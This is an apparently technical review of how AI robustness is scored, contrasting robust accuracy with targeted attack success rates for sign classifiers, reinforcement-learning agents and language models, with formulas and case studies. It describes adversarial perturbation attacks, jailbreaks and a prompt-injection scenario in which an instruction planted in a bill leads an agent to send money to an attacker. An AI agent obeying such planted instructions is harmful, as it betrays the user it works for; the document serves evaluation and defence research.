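# Worst-case performance and targeted harm elicitation as measures of AI robustness

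## The two ways of scoring robustness

Robustness is an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", a definition that *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) found widely accepted across technical standards and research papers. Those circumstances include an attacker choosing the system's inputs. Researchers commonly score resistance to attackers in two ways. Worst-case performance is how well a system does its task when someone picks the inputs, within stated limits, to make it do badly. Targeted harm elicitation tests whether someone can make the system produce a harmful behaviour specified in advance.

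If an attacker alters a 50 km/h road sign, a tester can score a car's sign-classifying software in two ways. The tester can check whether the software still reads "speed limit 50", in which case the software fails if it gives any other answer, such as "speed limit 60" or "stop". Or the tester can check only whether the software reads "stop", since a car that brakes hard on a fast road risks a rear-end collision. Under this second test, the attack fails if the software reads "speed limit 60".

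The same photographs can yield both scores. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) reports a test of a stop sign altered so that a classifier would read it as "Speed Limit 80", photographed from fifteen combinations of distance and angle. The classifier's top answer was "Speed Limit 80" in twelve cases, "Keep Right" in one and "Stop" in two. The paper reports a success rate of 80%, which counts only the twelve cases where the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. Counting any error raises the rate to 87% and leaves the classifier correct in 13% of cases. The two success rates are close here because all but one of the errors produced the chosen label.

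The two scores need not be close, and the targeted rate depends heavily on the target. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) tested three swaps. In digital tests on German signs, the best success rate was 96.1% for turning speed limits into the lowest limit (the car brakes), 99.9% for turning them into the highest (it accelerates), and 76.4% for turning a stop sign into a speed limit. The paper attributes the lower stop-sign rate to how little a stop sign resembles a speed sign. It also explains that attackers may want a specific error because it lets them cause specific damage, while an arbitrary error mostly disrupts service.

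### Threat models and formulas

These percentages mean little without a threat model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) breaks a threat model down into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal is to cause any error in an untargeted attack, or one particular output in a targeted attack. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" access, where the attacker knows the model's inner workings, to "black-box" access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs.

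For image classifiers, the usual limit on the attacker's capability is a perturbation budget, ε, which caps how much the attacker may change the picture. The most common version caps the change to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. In *RobustBench*, which describes a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that researchers choose such budgets so that no permitted change alters the correct label.

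Write C for the classifier, x₁ to x_N for the test inputs, y_i for the correct label of input x_i, and δ for the attacker's change. Robust accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{RA}_\epsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\big]$$

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A single harmful δ within the budget is enough to lose the input. An input that the classifier gets wrong before anyone touches it is lost too, because δ = 0 is a permitted change.

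The targeted attack success rate needs two more symbols, A(x_i) for the input after the attack and y_i* for the label the attacker wants:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{targeted}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C(A(x_i))=y_i^{*}\,\big]$$

Untargeted attacks have a success rate as well, but Dong and colleagues divide it by a different number. They count only the M inputs that the classifier got right before the attack:

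$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x_i)=y_i \ \text{ and }\ C(A(x_i))\neq y_i\,\big]$$

Some researchers choose their score because of its denominator. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses attack success rate on the grounds that robust accuracy mixes how well a model resists attack with how accurate it was before the attack.

The top three CIFAR-10 entries that Croce and colleagues reported show that ranking models by attack success rate can reverse their order on robust accuracy. Their ordinary accuracies were 92.23%, 91.10% and 88.50%, and their robust accuracies were 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%. Dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy gives the share of initially correct answers that survived attack, and subtracting that share from 100% gives untargeted success rates of 27.8%, 27.7% and 27.0%. The model in third place on robust accuracy is therefore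 the hardest of the three to break as measured by success rate, and the first is the easiest. The success rates differ by less than one percentage point, which is too little to justify choosing one model over another, but the order reverses even though these attacks don't target a particular harm.

### Three meanings of "worst-case"

Robust accuracy takes the worst result an attacker could get on each input, then averages over inputs, so it is a worst-case measure only for individual inputs. Suppose ten kinds of road sign are equally common, and a classifier has 98% robust accuracy on nine of them but 18% on stop signs. Its average is 90%, which is a poor measure of the danger from misclassified stop signs.

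"Worst-case" can also mean the result on the worst input or the worst group of inputs, which in this example is 18%. This meaning stops being useful when it refers to the single worst of all conceivable inputs, because every useful classifier then fails. Wang and colleagues recount an argument from Leino and co-workers that any classifier giving more than one answer has inputs arbitrarily close to a boundary between two labels, so a tiny change moves such an input across the boundary.

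Scoring by group is more workable. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related method in which the designer lists a set of possible disturbances, each with its own probabilities, and looks for the system with the best average result under the worst of them. If the set is so broad that it includes nearly everything, the best available strategy is to choose actions at random.

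Most published "worst-case" figures have a third meaning, performance under the particular attack that the testers ran. Testers rely on attacks because, as Croce and colleagues note, computing exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, and NP-hard (beyond any known efficient method) even for networks with a single layer. They run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might have caused errors on some of those inputs, so the count gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that stronger attacks yield lower reported accuracy and a tighter bound. Mathematical certification gives a lower bound, though often one far below the true value.

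RobustBench tightens its bound with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the same set but still describes the result as an upper bound, because someone may discover a stronger attack.

Targeted success rates also tend to make a system look more robust than it is, because testers measure only the least that a capable attacker could achieve. The rates depend on the number of attempts allowed and, for chatbots, on the automated judge that often decides what counts as a success.

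Performance under one fixed attack is also useful to measure. Dong and colleagues compare a defence that fails after 10 rounds of an attack with one that fails after 100. Both have a worst-case accuracy of zero, but the second takes more effort to break. They also found that which of two defences performs better can change with the budget or the number of rounds, so they plot results as curves and warn against ranking defences on a single setting.

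### From labels to rewards and requests

The two scores carry over to systems that do more than attach labels. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and learns a strategy that earns as much total reward as possible. Schott and colleagues give the attacker two possible long-term goals. With ξ for the attacker's strategy, τ for the run that results and R for the agent's total reward, the untargeted goal is

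$$\xi^{*}=\arg\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(\tau)]$$

that is, to leave the agent with as little reward as possible on average. This is a reward-minimising attack. In a behaviour-targeted attack the attacker brings a separate reward, R_ξ, for the behaviour they want, such as a crash of the vehicle that the agent controls:

$$\xi^{*}=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R_{\xi}(\tau)]$$

Testers measure worst-case performance by the reward the agent still earns under attack, and targeted harm elicitation by how far the attacker brought about the behaviour they chose. An agent can do badly on one measure and well on the other. For example, a driving agent that an attacker freezes at the kerb may earn almost nothing but hurt nobody, while one that drives well for an hour and then hits a car the attacker chose may already have collected most of its reward.

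For language models, the systems behind chatbots, both sorts of test are called robustness tests. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list benchmarks that make ordinary tasks harder. AdvGLUE swaps words, alters characters and paraphrases sentences in language-understanding questions, and R2ATA adds typing errors to reasoning problems. The score is accuracy, or the drop in accuracy from the clean version. They also list benchmarks such as JailbreakBench, which score how often the model complies with a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly, so careful testers also count refusals of harmless requests.

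In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for its user, such as a web page or an email. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces the weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Prompt injection matters most for agents, meaning here language models that can use tools and act on their output. A prompt injection test can give both scores at once by recording whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the planted instruction.

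The term "attack success rate" is thus misleading. Kumar and Mishra define it as the share of adversarial inputs that cause the intended failure, which covers a misclassified film review as well as a jailbreak. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which tested commercial systems, counts an attack as successful if the system fails to display the correct sign in time. This measures task failure, but many readers will assume the term refers to causing a harm the attacker chose.

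### Why the fields differ

Each field's scoring habits come largely from what it had available. An image benchmark has a correct label for every picture, and usually no wrong label is worse than another. Mistaking a frog for a truck, for example, is no worse than mistaking it for a deer. Causing any error at all is also the easiest goal for an attacker, so resisting it is the most demanding standard for a defender.

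Researchers in this field have always used targeted attacks, but seldom to measure harm. Dong and colleagues drew each image's target at random from the wrong labels. AutoAttack includes a targeted method as one more way to find errors of any kind. Wang and colleagues list "targeted robustness" as a separate concept and value it mainly as a relaxed condition that is easier to check when resources are short. The road-sign researchers were an exception, because different wrong labels have different consequences on a road.

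Reinforcement learning agents are trained on a reward, so the natural way to define damage is as a loss of reward. The attacker often stands in for differences between the real world and the simulator where designers usually train agents. Schott and colleagues present attacks largely as a way to prepare agents for those differences, and they say that black-box attacks serve this purpose more than they depict a realistic enemy. For that purpose, it makes sense to measure the general loss of reward and treat an attack meant to cause a particular crash as a special case.

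Chatbots can fail in a way that accuracy does not measure, since a model that gives correct instructions for making a weapon has lost no performance. Vassilev and colleagues explain that training on large amounts of general data gives models some abilities their developers do not want people to use, so developers add restrictions, which attackers then target. The NIST taxonomy therefore adds a category of attack for generative systems, "misuse enablement", which has no counterpart among predictive systems such as classifiers. Harmful compliance became the usual score for chatbots because it measures misuse enablement directly.

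The older NIST category of "integrity violation" combines the two ideas in one definition, in which the attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended task *and* produce what the attacker wants. Often both happen together. When they don't, a developer choosing between two systems may find that the two scores favour different ones, which is a rank reversal. One of the two questions that the choice of score raises is how often this happens in practice and under what conditions theory rules it out.

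The other question is which score has more predictive validity, meaning which better forecasts harm once people are using the system. The answer depends partly on the harm set, the outcomes that count as harmful in a given use, and these depend on much more than the model. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) made this point about stop signs. Signs go missing, and classifiers misread some unaltered ones, so a self-driving car has to cope with both whether or not anyone attacks it. A classifier that resists tiny alterations but does worse on ordinary signs may be no improvement. By the same reasoning, a high rate of "stop" signs read as "speed limit 80" shows that an attacker can choose the classifier's output, but it doesn't show whether the car would drive through the junction.

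## What theory says about when the scores can differ

For classifiers, a simple argument limits how far the two scores can diverge. Anyone who gets a classifier to read a "speed limit 50" sign as "stop" has also got it to make an error. The signs on which a targeted attack can succeed are therefore a subset of the signs on which an attacker can cause some error. One minus robust accuracy gives the share of signs in the larger group, so

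$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{targeted}}\le 1-\mathrm{RA}_\epsilon$$

A classifier with 98% robust accuracy has a targeted success rate of at most 2% for any wrong label, so its developer doesn't have to guess which label attackers want.

The inequality holds only if both tests use the same inputs and allow the attacker the same changes, and the target label is wrong for every input. For instance, high robust accuracy against changes of 8/255 per colour value does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who uses stickers. Measured rates can also violate the inequality, because a targeted attack sometimes succeeds on a picture that an untargeted attack failed to break. The tester then has to count that picture as an error. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023) note in *Group-based Robustness* that running a separate targeted attack for every wrong label finds more errors than an untargeted attack,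 though it takes one run per wrong label.

A developer can infer much less from low robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier distinguishes 43 kinds of sign, as in the standard German dataset, and attackers can cause an error on 60% of its "speed limit 50" signs. They can make the classifier give each of those signs at least one of the 42 wrong labels, so there must be a wrong label that they can produce on at least 60/42, or about 1.4%, of all "speed limit 50" signs. The rate for the one label that the developer worries about could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Even the best of the three CIFAR-10 models that Croce and colleagues reported, with a robust accuracy of 66.56%, could still have a targeted success rate of up to 33.44%.

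### A hundred speed-limit signs

Suppose a tester attacks two classifiers, using the same 100 speed-limit signs for both, and the harm to avoid is a false "stop".

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that attackers can make it misread | 40 | 60 |
| Signs that attackers can turn into "stop" | 30 | 5 |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Targeted success rate for "stop" | 30% | 5% |

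Classifier A has better robust accuracy than B but a worse targeted score, so this is a rank reversal. Both classifiers satisfy the inequality, since 30 is less than 40 and 5 is less than 60.

To see where the reversal comes from, write q for the share of misreadable signs that attackers can turn into "stop". Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{targeted}}=q\,(1-\mathrm{RA}_\epsilon)$$

For A, q is 30/40, or 75%. For B, it is 5/60, or about 8%. B has 1.5 times as many misreadable signs as A, so the order reverses whenever A's q is more than 1.5 times B's. Here it is nine times as large. Two classifiers with the same q always rank in the same order on both scores. A reversal would also be impossible if B's targeted rate were above 40%, because A's targeted rate can't exceed 40%.

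### Putting a price on each error

A single target label is usually too narrow a description of harm. If the danger is that a car brakes suddenly, "no entry" is as bad as "stop". The natural fix is to give each input a harm set, H_i, which contains every label that would be harmful there, and to count the inputs on which an attacker can reach any of them:

$$\mathrm{HR}_\epsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x_i+\delta)\in H_i\ \text{ for some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\big]$$

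This harm rate equals one minus robust accuracy if H_i contains every wrong label, and the targeted success rate of the best possible attack if H_i contains only the attacker's chosen label. Between those extremes, H_i can vary with the input. In the traffic example that motivates Lin and colleagues' "group-based" measure, misclassifying a 20 km/h sign is dangerous only if the model predicts one of three signs that demand an immediate stop. For a 120 km/h sign, predicting a limit of 20, 30, 50 or 60 km/h is also dangerous.

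A harm set gives all its members equal weight. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) replaces it with a cost matrix, which has one row for each true class and one column for each class the attacker might produce. Each entry is the penalty for that error. In one example, loosely based on a cheque forger, lowering a handwritten digit has no penalty, and raising it has a penalty equal to the square of the difference. Turning a 1 into a 2 therefore has a penalty of 1, and turning a 1 into a 9 has a penalty of 64.

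The simplest version of the matrix marks errors that matter with a one and all others with a zero. Zhang and Evans then measure the share of inputs for which they can't mathematically rule out an error that matters, excluding any class whose row is all zeros. If every error is marked with a one, this share is the ordinary robust error, or one minus certified robust accuracy. If the ones are all in a single column, it is a certified upper bound on the success rate of attacks aimed at that label. Both scores are therefore special cases of the same measure and differ only in which errors the matrix counts.

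With prices other than zero and one, the details of the formula matter. Zhang and Evans add up the prices of all the errors they can't rule out for an input. A sign that an attacker could turn into any of three wrong labels, each priced at 1, counts as 3. With every price at 1, their "robust cost" is therefore the average number of wrong labels within the attacker's reach, and not the error rate. Since an attacker can cause only one error at a time on a given sign, another option is to charge each input for its most expensive reachable error. With K for the cost matrix and zero as the price of a correct answer, this gives

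$$\text{worst-case cost}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ K\big(y_i,\,C(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

which does reduce to both scores, even when prices can take any value.

In the example with 100 signs, suppose a false "stop" has weight c and every other error has weight 1. The weighted total is then 30c + 10 for classifier A and 5c + 55 for classifier B. These are equal at c = 1.8, so B is the better choice if a false "stop" is more than 1.8 times as bad as any other error, and A is better if it is less. A developer can therefore choose between them without knowing the exact value of c, as long as they know whether it is above or below 1.8.

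Zhang and Evans also trained classifiers against their matrices and compared them with a classifier trained to resist all errors equally. With the general classifier, they couldn't rule out an attacker turning a 4 into a 9 for 10.08% of handwritten 4s. With a classifier trained against only that error, the figure was 1.02%, and accuracy on unaltered digits was slightly better. When they trained against every misreading of an odd digit, which is half of all possible errors, the rate fell only from 14.45% to 9.97%. These were small networks on what Zhang and Evans call toy datasets, but the smaller gain is to be expected, since a longer list of harms is closer to a list of all errors.

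### Rewards and opposed interests

Reinforcement learning has no correct label for each input, so the containment argument doesn't apply directly. Schott and colleagues describe two attacker objectives, minimising the agent's total reward R or maximising the attacker's own reward R_ξ. If R_ξ = −R, these are the same problem, because maximising −R minimises R. Worst-case performance and targeted harm elicitation then use the same attack and rank agents the same way.

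This is what game theorists call a zero-sum game, one in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In a general-sum game they needn't. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, give the exact boundary between the two. They call a game adversarial if, whenever one player prefers one outcome to another, the other player has the opposite preference. For players who may randomise and who judge gambles by their average payoff, they prove that a game is adversarial exactly when

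$$R_\xi=-\alpha R+\beta,\qquad \alpha>0$$

The attacker may measure gains on a different scale (α) or from a different starting point (β), but nothing else may differ.

This condition requires the preferences to be opposite for gambles as well as for certain outcomes, so reversing the ranking of outcomes is not enough. For example, a self-driving car might earn 10 for arriving on time, 5 for arriving late and 0 for crashing, while the attacker's payoffs for the same outcomes are 0, 1 and 10. The attacker can choose between an attack that always delays the car and one that crashes it 40% of the time and otherwise has no effect. The delay gives the car an average of 5 and the attacker 1, while the gamble gives the car 6 and the attacker 4. The attacker therefore prefers the gamble, but a reward-minimising attack would delay the car. A tester who ran only the reward-minimising attack would record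 a worst-case reward of 5 and never see a crash.

Researchers define the attacker's payoff in different ways. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which studied attackers who control an opponent in the agent's environment, gave each side its own reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) treats the attacker and victim as playing a zero-sum game, whatever their original relationship, because the attacker aims to minimise the victim's performance. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that two common definitions of the attacker's reward, the attacker's own gain and that gain minus the victim's reward, are equivalent in a zero-sum game. In a general-sum game they can favour different attacks. Suppose one attack earns the attacker 5 and leaves the victim with 5, while another earns the attacker 3 and leaves the victim with −4. The first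 attack gives the attacker a higher gain, but the second gives a larger difference (7 rather than 0).

What a defender has to know also depends on whether the attacker's goal is simply to minimise the defender's reward. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker sees it and picks the best response. The paper shows that in the zero-sum case, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, a defender can solve the game by finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. This defender maximises its worst-case reward. In the general-sum case, the best response depends on the attacker's goal, such as making the agent's actions match a target strategy as often as possible, and a defender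 who doesn't know that goal can't predict the response.

Worst-case reward is still informative in a general-sum game. It is a floor under the agent's own reward, which no attacker within the stated limits can break through, whatever they want. Sometimes it also puts a ceiling on harm. Let R_max be the most that any run can earn, let V be the agent's average reward under the attack that hurts it most, and suppose that every run in which the harm occurs earns at least L less than R_max. Then, under any permitted attack,

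$$P(\text{harm})\le\frac{R_{\max}-V}{L}$$

If R_max is 100, a crash reduces reward by at least 50, and worst-case reward is 95, attackers can cause a crash in at most 10% of runs. The classifier inequality is the special case in which the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so L = 1.

The ceiling is useful only when L is large enough. If a crash lowers the reward by 5 instead of 50, the formula gives 100%, which rules nothing out, and if the harm doesn't lower the reward, there is no ceiling. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, describe attacks that need not lower the system's total reward. An attacker might steer a self-driving car towards a particular shop, or get a recommendation system to promote certain products. A defence that only prevents loss of reward may not detect such attacks.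 Yamabe and colleagues write the defender's objective in a general form that penalises any increase in the attacker's reward, and they show that replacing that reward with −R gives the standard objective.

### Refusals and double tasks

Containment holds for classifiers because a picture has one correct label, so an answer can't be both correct and the attacker's choice. An agent that uses tools can complete the user's task and the attacker's in one run. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill could pay it and also follow an instruction an attacker planted in the bill to send money to the attacker's account.

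| | Attacker's goal met | Attacker's goal not met |
|---|---|---|
| **User's task done** | Pays the bill and sends the attacker money | Pays the bill |
| **User's task not done** | Sends the attacker money and leaves the bill unpaid | Stops, refuses or makes a harmless mistake |

Unlike a classifier, an agent can complete its task and cause the targeted harm in the same run. A sensible attacker may aim for this outcome, since a user whose bill was paid has less reason to check the account. An agent can also fail at its task without hurting anyone, for example by refusing to continue. Neither the set of failed runs nor the set of harmful runs therefore contains the other.

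Write U for the share of runs in which the agent finishes the user's task while under attack, H for the share in which the attacker's goal is met, and O for the share in which both happen. The most that anyone can conclude is

$$H\le (1-U)+O$$

We cannot infer H from a high U without knowing O. For example, one agent might finish 90 of 100 tasks and obey the attacker in 50 of those runs, while another stops in 80 runs and never obeys the attacker. The first agent is far better on task performance and far worse on harm.

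*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of prompt injection, checks the user's task and the attacker's goal with separate pieces of code. Its results show that a model can fail often and still do little harm. Under attack, the model Command-R+ failed at about 75% of the users' tasks but did what the attacker wanted in only 0.95% of cases. The second figure reflects incompetence rather than caution. Command-R+ completed only about 25% of tasks when nobody was attacking, and *AgentDojo* observes that weak models often can't carry out the attacker's task even when the injection works. Incompetence lowers both task completion and attack success, so a weak model can score badly on the first and well on the second.

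A defence can have a similar effect. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a recent model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with the PIGuard defence. PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from below 10% to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. The attack's success rate alone does not show this loss. *AutoDojo*'s own attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases, even with PIGuard in place.

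The argument also fails for chatbots, but for a different reason. Testers usually score task performance and jailbreak resistance on different inputs, so one set of failures can't contain the other. In a jailbreak, the user is also the attacker and completing the user's task is the harm, so refusal is the right response, though it would count as a failure on a reasoning problem.

Testers can restore containment by changing what counts as success. If the correct response to a harmful request is a refusal, then compliance is an error, and a high enough score for correct behaviour across those requests limits harmful compliance. *AgentDojo* does something similar for agents by defining utility under attack so that a case counts as solved only if the agent completed the task "without any adversarial side effects". Any run in the top-left cell therefore counts as a failure, and O drops out of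 the inequality. The guarantee then covers only the side effects that the tester's code checks for, and the tester must decide what counts as harmful before writing that code.

### Unnamed harms and trivial errors

The main objection to targeted harm elicitation is that a list of named harms leaves out the ones nobody thought of. For classifiers, the effect of these omissions can be bounded. If every harm on the list really is harmful, the true harm rate is at least the rate for the listed harms. Because every harm is an error, the true rate is also at most one minus robust accuracy. In the example with 100 signs, the true rate is between 30% and 40% for classifier A and between 5% and 60% for classifier B, so B's advantage depends on the list being nearly complete. If attackers can turn another 45 of B's signs into "no entry", and a car brakes just as hard for that, B's harm rate is 50%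 and A may be the safer choice.

Omissions do more damage when developers train against the list. In Zhang and Evans's training method, an error left out of the cost matrix has a value of zero, so the robustness part of training does nothing to discourage it. McMahan and colleagues warn that an attacker might lie about their method to bait the defender into a strategy that suits the attacker, and conclude that a defender should prepare for the worst possible attack instead of a known one. A defender also can't know which behaviour an attacker will want, so Yamabe and colleagues give a bound on the attacker's gain that holds for any target.

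One objection to worst-case performance is that it counts trivial errors the same as serious ones. Zhang and Evans give the example of a malware detector, where passing a malicious program as safe is worse than blocking a safe one. They argue that general robustness training uses much of a network's capacity to resist errors that no attacker would bother to cause. They also cite a proof by Mahloujifar and colleagues that, for some kinds of data, no classifier with a fixed rate of ordinary mistakes can be robust overall, because most inputs then lie close to a mistake. If a classifier can't resist every error, it makes sense to decide which errors it should resist first.

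Weighting each error by the harm it does answers this objection in principle, but someone has to choose the weights. Zhang and Evans found no obvious security harms to base them on in their own datasets and had to invent some. Even a correct matrix of weights covers only the damage each error would do if it happened, whereas expected damage in use also depends on how often attackers try to cause that error. These gaps are tolerable for a classifier, because robust accuracy still caps the harm from any error that the developer forgot or weighted too low.

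Agents have no such cap unless the task check covers the harm, so the objection about unnamed harms is much more serious for them. Suppose a tester lists unauthorised payments as the only harm. An attacker gets the agent to pay the user's bill correctly and then email the user's bank statements to a stranger. The agent finished its task and made no unauthorised payment, so it gets full marks on both scores.

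## Experiments on image classifiers

ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, many of them similar. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that confusing two similar classes, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman, may not mean much. They therefore tested ImageNet defences with targeted attacks, picking a random wrong label for each of 1,000 images and counting how often the attack made the classifier output that label. On two smaller datasets with only ten classes each, they let the attack cause any error.

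They recommended targeted success as the more meaningful metric only "for evaluating attacks", since producing a chosen label is harder than causing any error. For a defender, it is harder to show that attackers can't cause errors of any kind than to show that they can't produce a chosen label. A defence paper that appeared the next month followed this advice even though it was evaluating a defence.

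### Adversarial Logit Pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a penalty to adversarial training, which alters training images to cause errors and teaches the classifier to label the altered images correctly. The penalty applied whenever the classifier's logits, its raw scores for the classes, differed between an image and its altered version. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255. Adversarial training alone gave 3.9% accuracy under attack, and adding the penalty raised it to 27.9%. Citing Athalye and colleagues, they used only targeted attacks on ImageNet, in both training and testing.

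The 27.9% is the share of images that the classifier still labelled correctly when an attacker aimed for one particular wrong label, either a random one or the one the classifier rated least likely. An attacker who accepted any wrong label might have succeeded more often, so robust accuracy could have been lower than 27.9%. The targeted success rate could have been anything up to 72.1%, because some of the misclassified images may have been given a wrong label other than the target.

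Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, then tested the defence with longer attacks. Attacks of this kind alter an image in many small steps, each guided by the gradient, which measures how changing each colour value would affect the classifier's output. Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10 steps. Engstrom and colleagues raised the number of steps in the defence's released evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100, and accuracy dropped significantly. They then ran their own version of a standard attack for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy under targeted attack fell to 0.6%, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of images. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 0.1%.

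Attacks on the network defended by the penalty took more steps than attacks on an ordinary one, but both networks ended with roughly 0% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues had found something similar in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. These defences obscured the gradient, so attacks that followed it got stuck and the defences looked strong. Attacks designed to get round this broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

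Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The released model that Engstrom and colleagues attacked was a residual network, whereas the paper by Kannan and colleagues describes training Inception v3. Strictly, then, the 0.6% disproves robustness only for the released model, and outsiders could not check the 27.9%.

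Engstrom and colleagues also point out that testing the defence only against targeted attacks was a mistake. By the containment argument for classifiers, a targeted attack is harder to achieve than an untargeted one, so a defence shown to work only against targeted attacks is weaker than one shown to work against untargeted attacks.

For this classifier, the two scores agreed once the search was strong, with success rates of 98.6% for chosen labels and 99.9% for any error. They would agree for any classifier whose output an attacker fully controls, so this case reveals little about how the scores rank classifiers that partly resist attack. It does show how misleading either score can be when the attack is weak. The longer search lowered accuracy from a claimed 27.9% to 0.6%, while switching the goal from a chosen label to any error changed it by half a percentage point.

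Weak attacks can also change rankings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) scored a large collection of image classifiers under two test protocols, one of them AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. The average robustness score fell from 0.2 to 0.04 under AutoAttack because nearly all the models collapsed, though some adversarially trained ones kept an accuracy of around 0.6 to 0.7. *Beyond Accuracy* favors the other protocol because robustness dominates its overall ranking of models under AutoAttack, but the collapse matters more to someone worried about attackers.

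### Sixteen models in one benchmark

A fair comparison of the two scores requires many models, the same attacks and the same budgets. Dong and colleagues came close to this by running both untargeted and targeted attacks on sixteen models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Fourteen had a defence and two had ordinary training.

However, they published the targeted results only as curves, tabulated only the untargeted figures, and didn't calculate how well the two rankings agree. In their discussion, which draws on both kinds of attack, they conclude that adversarially trained models were the most robust, and they don't single out any model whose position depended on the attacker's goal. This is some evidence that the scores agree about the best models, but it doesn't show whether they agree about the order of the others.

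The untargeted figures don't determine that order, because low robust accuracy is compatible with a wide range of targeted success rates. But they show how much rankings can change even when the attacker's goal stays the same. All accuracies below are for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Model | One-step attack | Repeated-step attack | Attack using only the model's outputs (NES) |
|---|---|---|---|
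| Ordinary training | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 56.0% | 48.3% | 65.5% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 60.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% |
| Group of networks trained to differ (ADP) | 56.0% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| Predictions averaged over random noise (RSE) | 29.0% | 23.5% | 79.7% |

ADP matches PGD-AT under a one-step attack but loses most of its accuracy when the attacker takes more steps. Adversarial Logit Pairing had the same problem. RSE rises from third among these five to first when the attacker can't see inside the model. Dong and colleagues think RSE's random noise spoils the attacker's estimate of the gradient. Another attack that uses only the model's outputs brought RSE down to 48.6%, level with PGD-AT. Changes in the attack's strength or the attacker's knowledge can therefore reverse rankings on their own, so a tester checking whether the two scores disagree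 needs to hold both fixed.

### Group-based robustness

Lin and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how well the standard scores predict a specific harm. Their measure, group-based robustness, starts from a list P of pairs. Each pair consists of a true class and a class the attacker would like the classifier to give instead. With f(x) for the true class of an input, x′ for the version the attacker produces within the budget, and C for the classifier,

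$$\text{group-based robustness}=1-\Pr\big[\,(f(x),\,C(x'))\in P\,\big]$$

where x is a random input from one of the true classes on the list. On those inputs it equals one minus the harm rate defined earlier, so untargeted and targeted robustness are again the two extremes.

The full definition also covers attackers who need several errors at once. In one scenario, a bank vault opens only when a face-recognition system identifies three different members of staff. Burglars must get the system to mistake them for three different staff members, and they can choose which burglar impersonates whom.

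The main experiment used 43 kinds of German traffic sign and imagined an attacker who wants cars to slow down suddenly. The attacker had to make a classifier mistake a sign that sets or ends a speed limit for an order to stop or a limit no more than half the real one. Lin and colleagues used six network designs, five of them established, such as VGG and ResNet, and two limits on the change to an image, 8/255 per colour value and 0.5 in overall size. For each combination of design and limit, they trained 100 copies on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed that sets the network's starting weights.

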